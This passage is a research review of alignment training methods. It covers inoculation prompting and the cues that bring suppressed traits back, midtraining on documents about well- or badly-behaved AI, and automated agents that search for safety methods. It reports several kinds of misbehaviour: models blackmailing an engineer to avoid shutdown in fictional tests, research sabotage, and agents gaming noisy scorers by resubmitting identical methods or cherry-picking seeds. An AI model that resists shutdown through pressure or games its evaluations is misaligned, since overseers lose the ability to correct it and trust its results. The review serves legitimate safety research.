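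Dubiński and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment with eight seeds. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not.

In another experiment, they mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography into 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those 90 answers. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of the ten rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but almost always did with it. The instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but led others to claim to be Hitler up to 90% of the time.

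The method failed in the tenth model, which Dubiński and colleagues left out of the later analysis. A team that trains only one model could easily miss a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, or could get the failed run and wrongly reject the method. A second, very different instruction suppressed the claim in every run, and only very similar wordings brought it back. The choice of instruction therefore affected both how reliably the method worked and how many cues could undo it.

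Conditional misalignment also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of ordinary helpful conversations and insecure code, with the code making up 20% of the data. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but to 22.3% when asked to answer in the form of computer code.

The cues that bring a trait back look arbitrary to a reader, but they may resemble the training examples in the model's activations. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen models against several kinds of bad advice. The smaller model was misaligned in 1.2% of answers with no system prompt and 48.1% with the original inoculation instruction. They then tried many other prompts and compared the activations each one produced with the average activations on the inoculated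 training examples. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how much misalignment a prompt brought back, compared with 0.67 for similarity of meaning between the texts. In a larger model the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. Developers could use activation similarity to choose which prompts to test, though the evidence is only correlational.

### Why production training may differ

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training its Claude models and reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues considered why it might work better there. In reinforcement learning, a model usually trains on its own answers. If it wrote them under the inoculation instruction, they should already be likely given that instruction, so the rationale implies less conditional misalignment.

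They tested this by fine-tuning models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 was given its training instruction again, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if it had written the wrong answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. In a further test with five sets of training answers, conditional misalignment rose with the answers' average −ln p, a measure of how much they surprised the model. This is some of the best support for the rationale, since it links the harm to the amount of surprise and not just to whether an instruction was present.

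Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 was 18.4% after training on another model's plain answers and 3.1% when the data included reasoning about why the user wanted a wrong answer. It was 6.3% when the data kept the reasoning markers but not the text between them, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the improvement. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

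### Variants built on a diagnosis

Dymkiewicz and colleagues argue that plain inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody asks for the bad trait. Their stratified version repeats a small set of examples without the trait, 5% of the data in the main experiments, until they make up a quarter of training. These clean examples have varied prompts that don't request the trait, and all other examples have the inoculation instruction. Across six combinations of model and trait, with three seeds each, the stratified version reduced leakage and kept more of the wanted trait than plain inoculation did.

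To check the explanation, they repeated the clean examples just as often but added the inoculation instruction to all of them. This helped less, so the choice of prompts contributes to the benefit, as their argument implies. They found the right amount of repetition by experiment, since the argument does not determine it.

To test whether the benefit survives a change of model, Africa and Holmes applied the stratified method to newer models and compared it with other variants on the sports data. The trigger rate in this table is the share of answers to general questions that are misaligned when a user types the inoculation instruction or something close to it. Each cell lists results for Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, in that order.

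| Method | Leakage | Retention (%) | Trigger rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 / 0.769 / 0.425 | 89.7 / 94.5 / 49.5 | 54.2 / 38.7 / 1.7 |
| Plain inoculation | 0.285 / 0.194 / 0.424 | 19.3 / 14.3 / 25.8 | 43.9 / 28.7 / 13.9 |
| Stratified | 0.137 / 0.124 / 0.244 | 96.2 / 77.0 / 48.5 | 32.1 / 19.5 / 12.2 |
| Adapter | 0.321 / 0.220 / 0.320 | 2.5 / 6.0 / 1.3 | 8.4 / 44.3 / 1.0 |
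| New token | 0.119 / 0.120 / 0.216 | 98.5 / 89.2 / 48.8 | 0.1 / 5.6 / 1.0 |

On OLMo, plain inoculation was worse than no inoculation, because it left leakage unchanged, halved retention and created a trigger that had hardly existed before. The stratified method reduced leakage on all three models and largely preserved the history, but users could still bring back the misalignment by typing the instruction.

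One way to prevent this is to use a cue that nobody can type. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that brings out the trait during training. Developers then remove the adapter. In Africa and Holmes's test, this method erased nearly all of the history.

Africa and Holmes instead invent a new token. They train it on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the trait, use it as the inoculation instruction, and delete it before release. They also include clean examples, as the stratified method does. When they put the token back, the dangerous advice returned, so the method hides the trait rather than removing it. A computer search with access to the weights found typed prompts that brought back much of the dangerous advice on Gemma and some on OLMo, but not on Qwen. The method failed on sycophancy and harassment.

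O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, also use a new token but give it a meaning much earlier, during midtraining, when the model reads documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a "quarantine" mode marked by the token. The researchers then fine-tune the model on risky advice with the token in the system prompt and test it without the token. A model with 120 billion parameters gave risky advice at a rate of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for a model that had the same system prompts but not the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 0.17 and 0.41. The results did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation with 64 rephrasings did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. Prompts similar to those used in training still brought misalignment back without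 the token.

Each of these variants started from an explanation of what was wrong with plain inoculation, but their developers still chose many details by trial and error. Africa and Holmes chose their recipe for training the token after 96 pilot runs on smaller models. When they initialized the token from the word "dangerous" instead of "thing", the trigger rate on Gemma rose to 23%. On a coding task, four tokens trained in the same way on Qwen gave leakage between 0.04 and 0.14, and they found no reliable way to predict which token would work best.

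## Training on documents about how AI systems behave

Inoculation prompting changes the instructions that accompany the training answers. Another method works earlier, on the documents from which a model learns what AI systems are like. Pretraining text includes technical papers about deceptive AI and science fiction such as the story of HAL 9000, a computer that kills its crew. When a prompt tells a pretrained model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do. If many of the AI systems in its training text lie or resist shutdown, the model may do the same. This hypothesis is called self-fulfilling misalignment, after a 2025 essay by Alex Turner.

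The hypothesis suggests a remedy: add documents about well-behaved AI systems during pretraining or midtraining. This could help even if the hypothesis is false, for example by teaching the model which answers developers want. It could also fail even if the hypothesis is true, because later training might override it. Researchers can partly separate the hypothesis from the remedy by also training a model on documents about badly behaved AI, which should make the model behave worse if models copy the AI systems in their training text.

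### One per cent of the text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed menacing non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. They trained the last two on ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

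The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad action. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. Other language models had written about 2,800 documents of each kind for every one of the 2,671 questions based on articles. They wrote none for the 1,503 questions based on a textbook, so the results on those questions show whether the effect spreads to questions the documents weren't written for. The table gives the share of bad choices before any post-training.

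| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The remedy had a large effect, even on questions for which the team had no documents. The evidence for the hypothesis is weaker. Removing discussion of AI helped, as we would expect if that discussion does harm. But adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the misbehavior score by only 6 points on the questions they were written for, and not at all on the others. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% doesn't indicate a preference for misbehaving.

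All four models then had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples of AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, contrary to the hypothesis. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. When they added the bad examples only late in training, the harm lasted through post-training. The direction of the effect therefore depended on when the documents were added, which is not part of the hypothesis.

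Timing mattered much less for the good examples. After post-training and without the special system prompt, models chose the bad action 13.2% of the time if they had received the examples throughout pretraining, and 15.2% if they had received a tenth as many synthetic tokens in a short extra stage at the end. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model.

A commenter in an online discussion of *Alignment Pretraining* guessed that much of the effect came from the similarity between the documents and the test questions. The textbook results only partly rule this out, because the same language model wrote both sets of questions, in the same two-option format and about the same kinds of risk. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

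Models trained on the documents also scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven tests of general ability. Scores on two of these tests, covering school science and physical common sense, fell by 11 points when the documents were included throughout pretraining. Some of this could be due to a different data order. Each pretraining run took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip, so Tice and colleagues did only one per condition and could not check. Their error bars show how much the results varied between eight ways of formatting the questions.

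They also warn that their post-training was simple. It did not include reinforcement learning or training in step-by-step reasoning, which are now standard at large developers. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic text, whereas the test covered deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those risks might have left less for the documents to improve.

### A larger model and reasoning training

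In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported tests of some of what Tice and colleagues had left out. It described three training runs of a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. After pretraining, one copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers skipped safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

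| Test | Good examples against bad examples | Compared with no documents |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the original study | Good examples did better, by a smaller margin than before | The model without documents came in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on all but two, and each kind won one of those | Both kinds did as well or better |
| Tests of agents carrying out tasks | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

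Only the result on the original questions carried over, and it was smaller, especially for the textbook questions. In the chat tests, whether the AI systems in the documents behaved well or badly no longer made much difference. Neither kind of document made an overall difference in the agent tests, which included coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating. Reinforcement learning changed the scores on the chat and agent tests more than the documents did.

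The chat results fit the hypothesis least well. Training on bad examples did not make the model worse than training on no documents, and on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing it worked better than training on good examples. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might make alignment more prominent in the model. That would also fit Tice and colleagues' finding that early bad examples seemed to help after post-training. If this explanation is right, the remedy can work without models copying the AI systems they learn about.

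OpenAI did not test spreading the documents throughout pretraining, using documents that explain a developer's rules, or combining the documents with safety training. It also didn't check whether the documents made models better at recognising when they are being tested, which could raise scores without improving behaviour elsewhere. The effect did not survive in this experiment, but the model, the amount of synthetic text, the mix of data and the post-training all changed at once, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

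### Reasons, stories and a constitution

Anthropic reported better results with different documents in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. The team concluded that the cause was a gap in the safety training rather than some part of training that encouraged this behavior. The safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the tests gave the model tools, such as email, and a goal to pursue. In a situation that the safety training didn't cover, the model seemed to fall back on what pretraining text had taught it about AI. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

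They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several sets of conversations and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with a good choice | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with a good choice and ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
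| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the advice examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model helps the user think it through but never faces that choice itself. Training on this small dataset gave test scores as good as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and the model also did better in a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the test improved test scores without a matching improvement in the audit. Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is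 better evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The second and third rows of the table support this conclusion. The model declines to misbehave in both sets of examples, and the main difference is how it explains itself. But a developer who copied only the idea of training on advice could easily fail. The team had Claude rewrite every answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In the health researchers' terms, the core function seems to be showing good reasoning, and giving advice is one form of it.

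The team also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. A large set of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so similarity to the test can't easily explain the improvement. This result is therefore better evidence than the results on Tice and colleagues' questions that changing a model's picture of AI can change its behaviour. However, the team did not try stories about badly behaved AI, so the experiment can't show whether the models imitated the characters or whether, as OpenAI suggested, any text on the subject helps. The team also doesn't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote many of them to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and managing self-criticism, but accept that any stories about kind and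 ethical AI might have worked as well.

The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning in a smaller Claude model, while the effect OpenAI found mostly disappeared. The studies differed in ways that could explain this. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, so the training reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to mathematics and coding problems, which did not reinforce what its documents had taught the model about behaving well. The two studies also used different documents.

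Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is much less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues describe the datasets that did best of the many variants they tried, and they also found poor generalisation when they trained on cases like the test. Lindsey is describing what usually happens, but works on a team that investigates Claude's misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems, and that probably sees more failures than successes. Lindsey's statement is a judgement from experience, not an experimental result, but it is a good reason not to treat the results with Sonnet 4 as typical.

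### Trying it elsewhere

Kutasov and colleagues warned that undocumented details might matter at other companies. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (June 2026) supports this. The researchers adapted the approach to Gemini 3 Flash, using documents about a Gemini with good traits and conversations in which the model showed those traits. They then tested the model in unfamiliar situations. In one, it played a therapist, and another model played a client with delusions who tried to get the therapist to agree with them.

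Fine-tuning on the conversations improved results on all four safety tests, and midtraining on the documents improved most of them. But the researchers had first spent weeks on midtraining without any benefit, and their early attempts often badly damaged the model's general abilities. The versions that worked started from a pretrained model instead of a finished assistant, and used a fuller description of the traits, including when not to apply them. The researchers mostly did not test these changes separately, so they can't say which were necessary. The rationale held up in that a version of the method eventually worked, but it gave the researchers little help in finding that version.

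Patterns in the data caused some of the trouble. To teach the model not to guess what users meant, the researchers wrote examples in which it asked for clarification. Each example was sensible, but the trained model asked for clarification even when asked "What is 1+1?" The researchers also found that ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers less likely without making the preferred ones more likely, similar to the failure that Razin and colleagues had analysed.

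The researchers suspected that a model agreed with delusions too readily because too many of its training answers opened by validating the user's feelings. They removed those answers and retrained. The new model opened that way less often, but it agreed with delusions about as much as before.

### Two per cent of the fine-tuning data

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test on open-weight models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a job that the models would have few existing associations with, instead of repeating Anthropic's experiments. The model assigns ships' crews to trading runs. It can follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crew that has had the least, or it can pick the cheapest crew.

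The researchers midtrained models on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, dispatchers who maximise profit, or unrelated subjects. After general instruction training, every model learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest. Only the midtraining documents could therefore indicate which motive explained the choices. The table shows how often models then followed the charter when doing so meant not choosing the cheapest crew.

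| Model | Midtraining tokens | Unrelated documents | Charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 50 million | 9% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 50 million | 22% | 65% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 190 million | 43% | 75% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 190 million | 37% | 90% |

The documents had hardly any effect on the smallest model but a large effect on the other three. This is clear evidence that documents can determine which motive a model learns from ambiguous examples, and that this effect can persist as models get larger.

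The effect of midtraining did not survive a small change in the fine-tuning data. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew, GLM followed the charter only 13% of the time instead of 90%. Using a billion tokens of midtraining instead of 190 million raised this only to 17%. In conversation, the model still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a developer who relied on interviews would have thought that the midtraining had worked. Similarly, in Google DeepMind's early attempts, models could name the traits before they reliably showed them.

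The effect of the charter documents also depended on the type of training. When Baines and colleagues taught a Gemma 4 model the job through reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 8 points, much less than with supervised fine-tuning. Models that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheaper crew anyway.

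Researchers hope this kind of midtraining will lead a model to apply principles to cases that nobody has demonstrated. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM but only from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Many of the documents contained worked examples of dispatchers applying the charter. When the researchers replaced these with general descriptions, charter-following in the 12-billion-parameter model fell from 65% to 37%, not far above the 22% for unrelated documents. Much of the effect therefore came from the demonstrations in the documents rather than from descriptions of the principles.

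These results may exaggerate how fragile the method is for real values. Nothing else in a model's training supports an invented rule about ships' crews, whereas much text and safety training supports not blackmailing people. Baines and colleagues also say that large developers probably have better recipes. But real training data are never perfectly consistent, so having 2% conflicting examples is not unusual.

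### Scale, pipeline and seed

For this method, a new training pipeline has been a harder test than a new seed is likely to be. Chang and colleagues' single models had a chance error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. If Tice and colleagues' models vary by a similar amount, chance can't explain the 25-point gap that remained after post-training, but it could explain the 6 points they attributed to documents about badly behaved AI. This comparison is rough because Chang and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks in smaller models.

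Baines and colleagues trained four control models for the dispatch experiments, all versions of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, on increasing amounts of unrelated text. In order of increasing text, the models followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time. There is no steady trend, and much of the variation may be chance. Variation of this size makes the 8-point effect under reinforcement learning very uncertain, but it is far smaller than the 77 points that GLM lost when 2% of its fine-tuning examples changed.

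Trying a method in a new pipeline is a harder test of it, but not always a more informative one. It also involves a new training run, so a single failure could come from the interaction between method and pipeline or from run noise. OpenAI's result has this problem because OpenAI ran each condition once and changed several things at once. Baines and colleagues' test with 2% of the examples is easier to interpret because they changed only one thing and the effect was large.

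None of these studies measured both kinds of variation thoroughly, though Baines and colleagues came closest. They varied the model, the amount of midtraining and the fine-tuning method, but trained only one model for most combinations. They repeated only the last fine-tuning stage, five times, on 12-billion-parameter models, so nobody knows how much a new midtraining run would change the results.

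Repeating the midtraining can take little compute. Tice and colleagues' short extra stage used a billion tokens, while a full run used 550 billion. At the same rate per token, the short stage would take about 36 hours on one chip, compared with 20,000 hours for the full run, plus the time for post-training. A team could run the short stage with ten seeds and then put each model through two kinds of post-training. This would separate the effect of the pipeline from chance in the late stages, though all ten models would still share one pretraining run.

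## Researchers' ideas against methods found by automated search

Google DeepMind's researchers spent weeks on trial and error before their documents about a well-behaved Gemini helped. AI agents can now do much of this work. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents propose, train and score 1,601 safety methods. They then compared the best methods with ideas that experienced researchers had no chance to test.

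### How the search worked

The study covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document the model is processing). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix the problem in a small open-weight model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of published methods, looked at the other agents' results, chose a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The rules barred agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour or training on benchmark questions.

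Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the method had closed:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. Shares of 75%, 75% and 6% have an ordinary average of 52% but a geometric mean of 32%. If one benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero, so a method can't score well by improving only one benchmark.

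A capability check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow precise instructions. The check was loose, since a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. All ten reported methods lowered instruction-following, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw.

Before training, the agent had to write a short paper explaining why the failure arises and why the method should fix it. The system froze this text before any result came in, and a monitoring model checked that the code matched it. But the rationales were not independent of earlier methods' results, because an agent proposing the 150th method had usually seen the results of many of the previous 149.

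### Thirty ideas and no second try

Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers spent up to eight hours on each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and ran the training with three seeds.

The best searched method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the search took 6.4 hours on average to find a better method. On jailbreaks, the searched method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, the searched method closed 26% and the best human idea 12%. On deception, the searched method closed 82%. Anthropic reports an average of 20% for the six human ideas on deception, but the best of them came much closer to the searched method. On three failures, no human idea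 that passed the capability check scored above zero.

A good idea can score zero, because one benchmark that fails to improve is enough, and a slightly low learning rate could be the reason. The researcher who proposed the best deception idea called its settings "starting values to tune" and warned that too small an update would score zero just like a broken one. An agent would see the zero, change the setting and try again, but the researchers couldn't, which is an extreme form of unequal tuning. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison isn't direct, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

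The same study also tested whether human ideas are useful as a starting point. In 30 new runs, agents had to implement a researcher's idea faithfully and then improve it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. These runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Both groups read the same published literature, so the result is weak evidence about the value of human ideas in general. It suggests only that one more idea adds little for an agent that has already read the field's papers.

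Giving five agents five different human ideas for jailbreaks didn't help either. The agents tried a wider range of methods at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, found that different starting points did help. Agents were asked to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Nine agents with different research directions made faster progress and ended with better results than nine without them. But the directions were deliberately vague. When the team had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the search went much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. A vague direction may help because it leaves the agent free to react to early results.

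In that study, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97%. So a lack of iteration can't be the only reason people lose these comparisons, but the researchers were tuning old methods rather than inventing new ones, and the agents had no limit on submissions.

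### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

Other evidence suggests that researchers are poor at telling which untested ideas will work. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed language-processing researchers pairs of ideas from recent papers and asked which had done better. Panels of five, voting by majority, were right on 48.9% of 45 pairs. With so few pairs the standard error is about 7 points, so the panels may have been slightly better than chance, but not by much. The best researcher on each topic reached 60%, but this figure is inflated because the team chose the best researchers using their answers to the same questions.

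Ratings of untested ideas can mislead too. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas written by experts or a language model. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts' once the ideas had been carried out, and the experts' ideas then scored higher on many measures.

Newer models are better at predicting experimental results. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models how much each of 269 proposed changes would affect a score. The best model's predictions, from Claude Opus 5.5, accounted for about half of the variance in the effects and got the direction right 82% of the time. All five models underestimated large changes. The direction was easier to guess than in ordinary research, because half of the proposals were meant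 to make the score worse. The experiments also used standard prediction tasks, such as estimating taxi fares, not safety training.

A researcher who trusts a good rationale without testing it is therefore relying on a kind of judgement that often fails. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, researchers would probably have done much better if they could have run even ten quick experiments.

### The best of 150 noisy scores

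The methods found by search also had a statistical advantage, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Each winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than that method's true performance.

Suppose all 150 methods are equally good and noise gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure). The highest of 150 draws from a bell curve averages 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring method would look 2.65 × 5 ≈ 13 points better than it is.

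Luck also raises the score of the best human idea, but by less. There are four ideas per failure, and averaging each over three seeds reduces the noise to 5/√3 ≈ 2.9 points. The highest of four draws is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so luck adds about 3 points. The searched method would therefore score about 10 points higher even if all the methods were equally good.

The bias shrinks if the methods really differ, because the winner is then more likely to have won on merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this. In its simplest form, where the errors are independent, it is

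overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where e is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the standard deviation of the methods' true scores, and κ is the 2.65 from before. With e = 5, the overstatement is 13 points when s is 0, about 9 when s is 5, and about 4 when s is 15.

Noise of this size can't explain a lead of 57 points on jailbreaks. It could explain much of the 14-point lead on sycophancy.

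Hu and Tang also measured the bias in practice by letting language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keeping whichever version scored best on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks averaged about 200 questions each, so their bias from a limited set of questions is probably closer to the 1 to 5 point range. But Hu and Tang's models were never retrained, whereas a training method found by search can also score best because of a lucky training run.

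Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the winning method's observed score from the average score that winners would get on new data if the whole search were repeated. Anthropic's summary reports that repeated searches on deception closed 85% of the gap on average, which is a step towards the second figure. The 82% is therefore unlikely to have come from one lucky search. However, each repeat's winner was also the highest of many scores, so averaging the repeats doesn't remove the bias.

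### Rerunning a method in the hope of luck

Some of the agents noticed the noise and tried to exploit it. Chen and colleagues used a monitoring model to look for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of these reruns reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported method.

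An agent gains from rerunning a method only if the score varies enough to change the method's rank. With the 5 points of noise assumed above, the best of four identical submissions would score about 5 points higher on average than a single submission. Near the top of a leaderboard, where many methods are similar, that could easily exceed the gain from a real improvement.

Agents in other studies have used the same trick. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a team at Arcadia Impact describes an agent that decided the hidden test was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical configurations in a row. In another task, where a language model graded a blog post, all the agents eventually resubmitted the same text. Wen, Qiu and colleagues saw a more elaborate version, in which an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the best one and used it to train the next generation.

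The monitor can catch an agent that submits exactly the same thing twice, but removing this kind of cheating doesn't remove the selection bias. An agent that makes 20 trivial changes to one method also gets 20 chances at a high score from noise, and no rule forbids that.

### What carried over

The best way to address the bias is to use a test that played no part in choosing the winner. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. For the remaining tests, Chen and colleagues chose among the leading methods by highest held-out score. They tested the resulting models with Petri, an automated auditor that generates new scenarios and runs conversations of up to five turns. The chosen methods made the models safer than before for almost every failure and conversation length.

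Chen and colleagues also applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the held-out benchmark remained. For four of the failures, the larger model came from a different family. The method for power seeking, for example, moved from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to a Phi model with 14 billion. A new base model also means a new training run, so a method that had worked only because of one lucky run would probably have failed here. This is good evidence that the methods survive a change of model, but the tests compared them only with untrained models. The paper doesn't report how the human ideas did on these tests. Nobody had selected those ideas for their benchmark scores, so their gains might have shrunk less on the new models.

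The audits also suggest that the last gains in the ranking brought little benefit. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points in the ranking for two failures, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which lower scores are safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
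| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winner was no safer on deception than a method from the middle of the ranking. We would expect this if the top scores were partly due to luck or quirks of the benchmarks. But it may also be that small models can't become much safer with 30 minutes of training, and eight audited methods are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Searching against a single benchmark gave much worse results. Three teams of agents each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and each improved its score. But on three other benchmarks that a team hadn't used, its winning method made almost no difference on average.

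The agents' methods in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' study carried over less well. The team took two methods found on chat data and tried them on mathematics and coding. The best one worked on both, but the other failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were much worse there. A third test, at production scale with Claude Sonnet 4, showed a gain of half a point, within the noise. The team thinks the model's own preferences were too weak a signal for the method to use. In both failures, the method lacked something it depends on, which a developer who understood the method could have checked for in advance, though the team identified it only afterwards.

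### Tested reasoning against untested reasoning

The methods found by automated search beat the researchers' ideas, but they had written rationales too, and most used mechanisms from published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach adapted from a 2023 technique. The study therefore doesn't show that methods do better without a rationale.

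On deception, the best human idea and the best searched method shared what the health researchers call a core function and differed in form. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own answers as targets. The human idea focused on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The searched method used pairs of examples that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without contradicting everything. The searched method scored 20% better, though some of that lead is probably selection bias. The shared rationale therefore seems to have produced most of the benefit, while repeated testing improved the details.

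In the same human proposal, the researcher ruled out DPO because of a failure that Razin and colleagues had traced, in which training against bad answers also made good ones less likely. On power seeking, however, 95% of the agents' methods used preference training, mostly DPO, and the best closed 41% of the gap. Deception and power seeking are different failures, so the warning against DPO may still have been right for deception. But a developer who applied it everywhere would have missed a method that the agents found useful by trying it.

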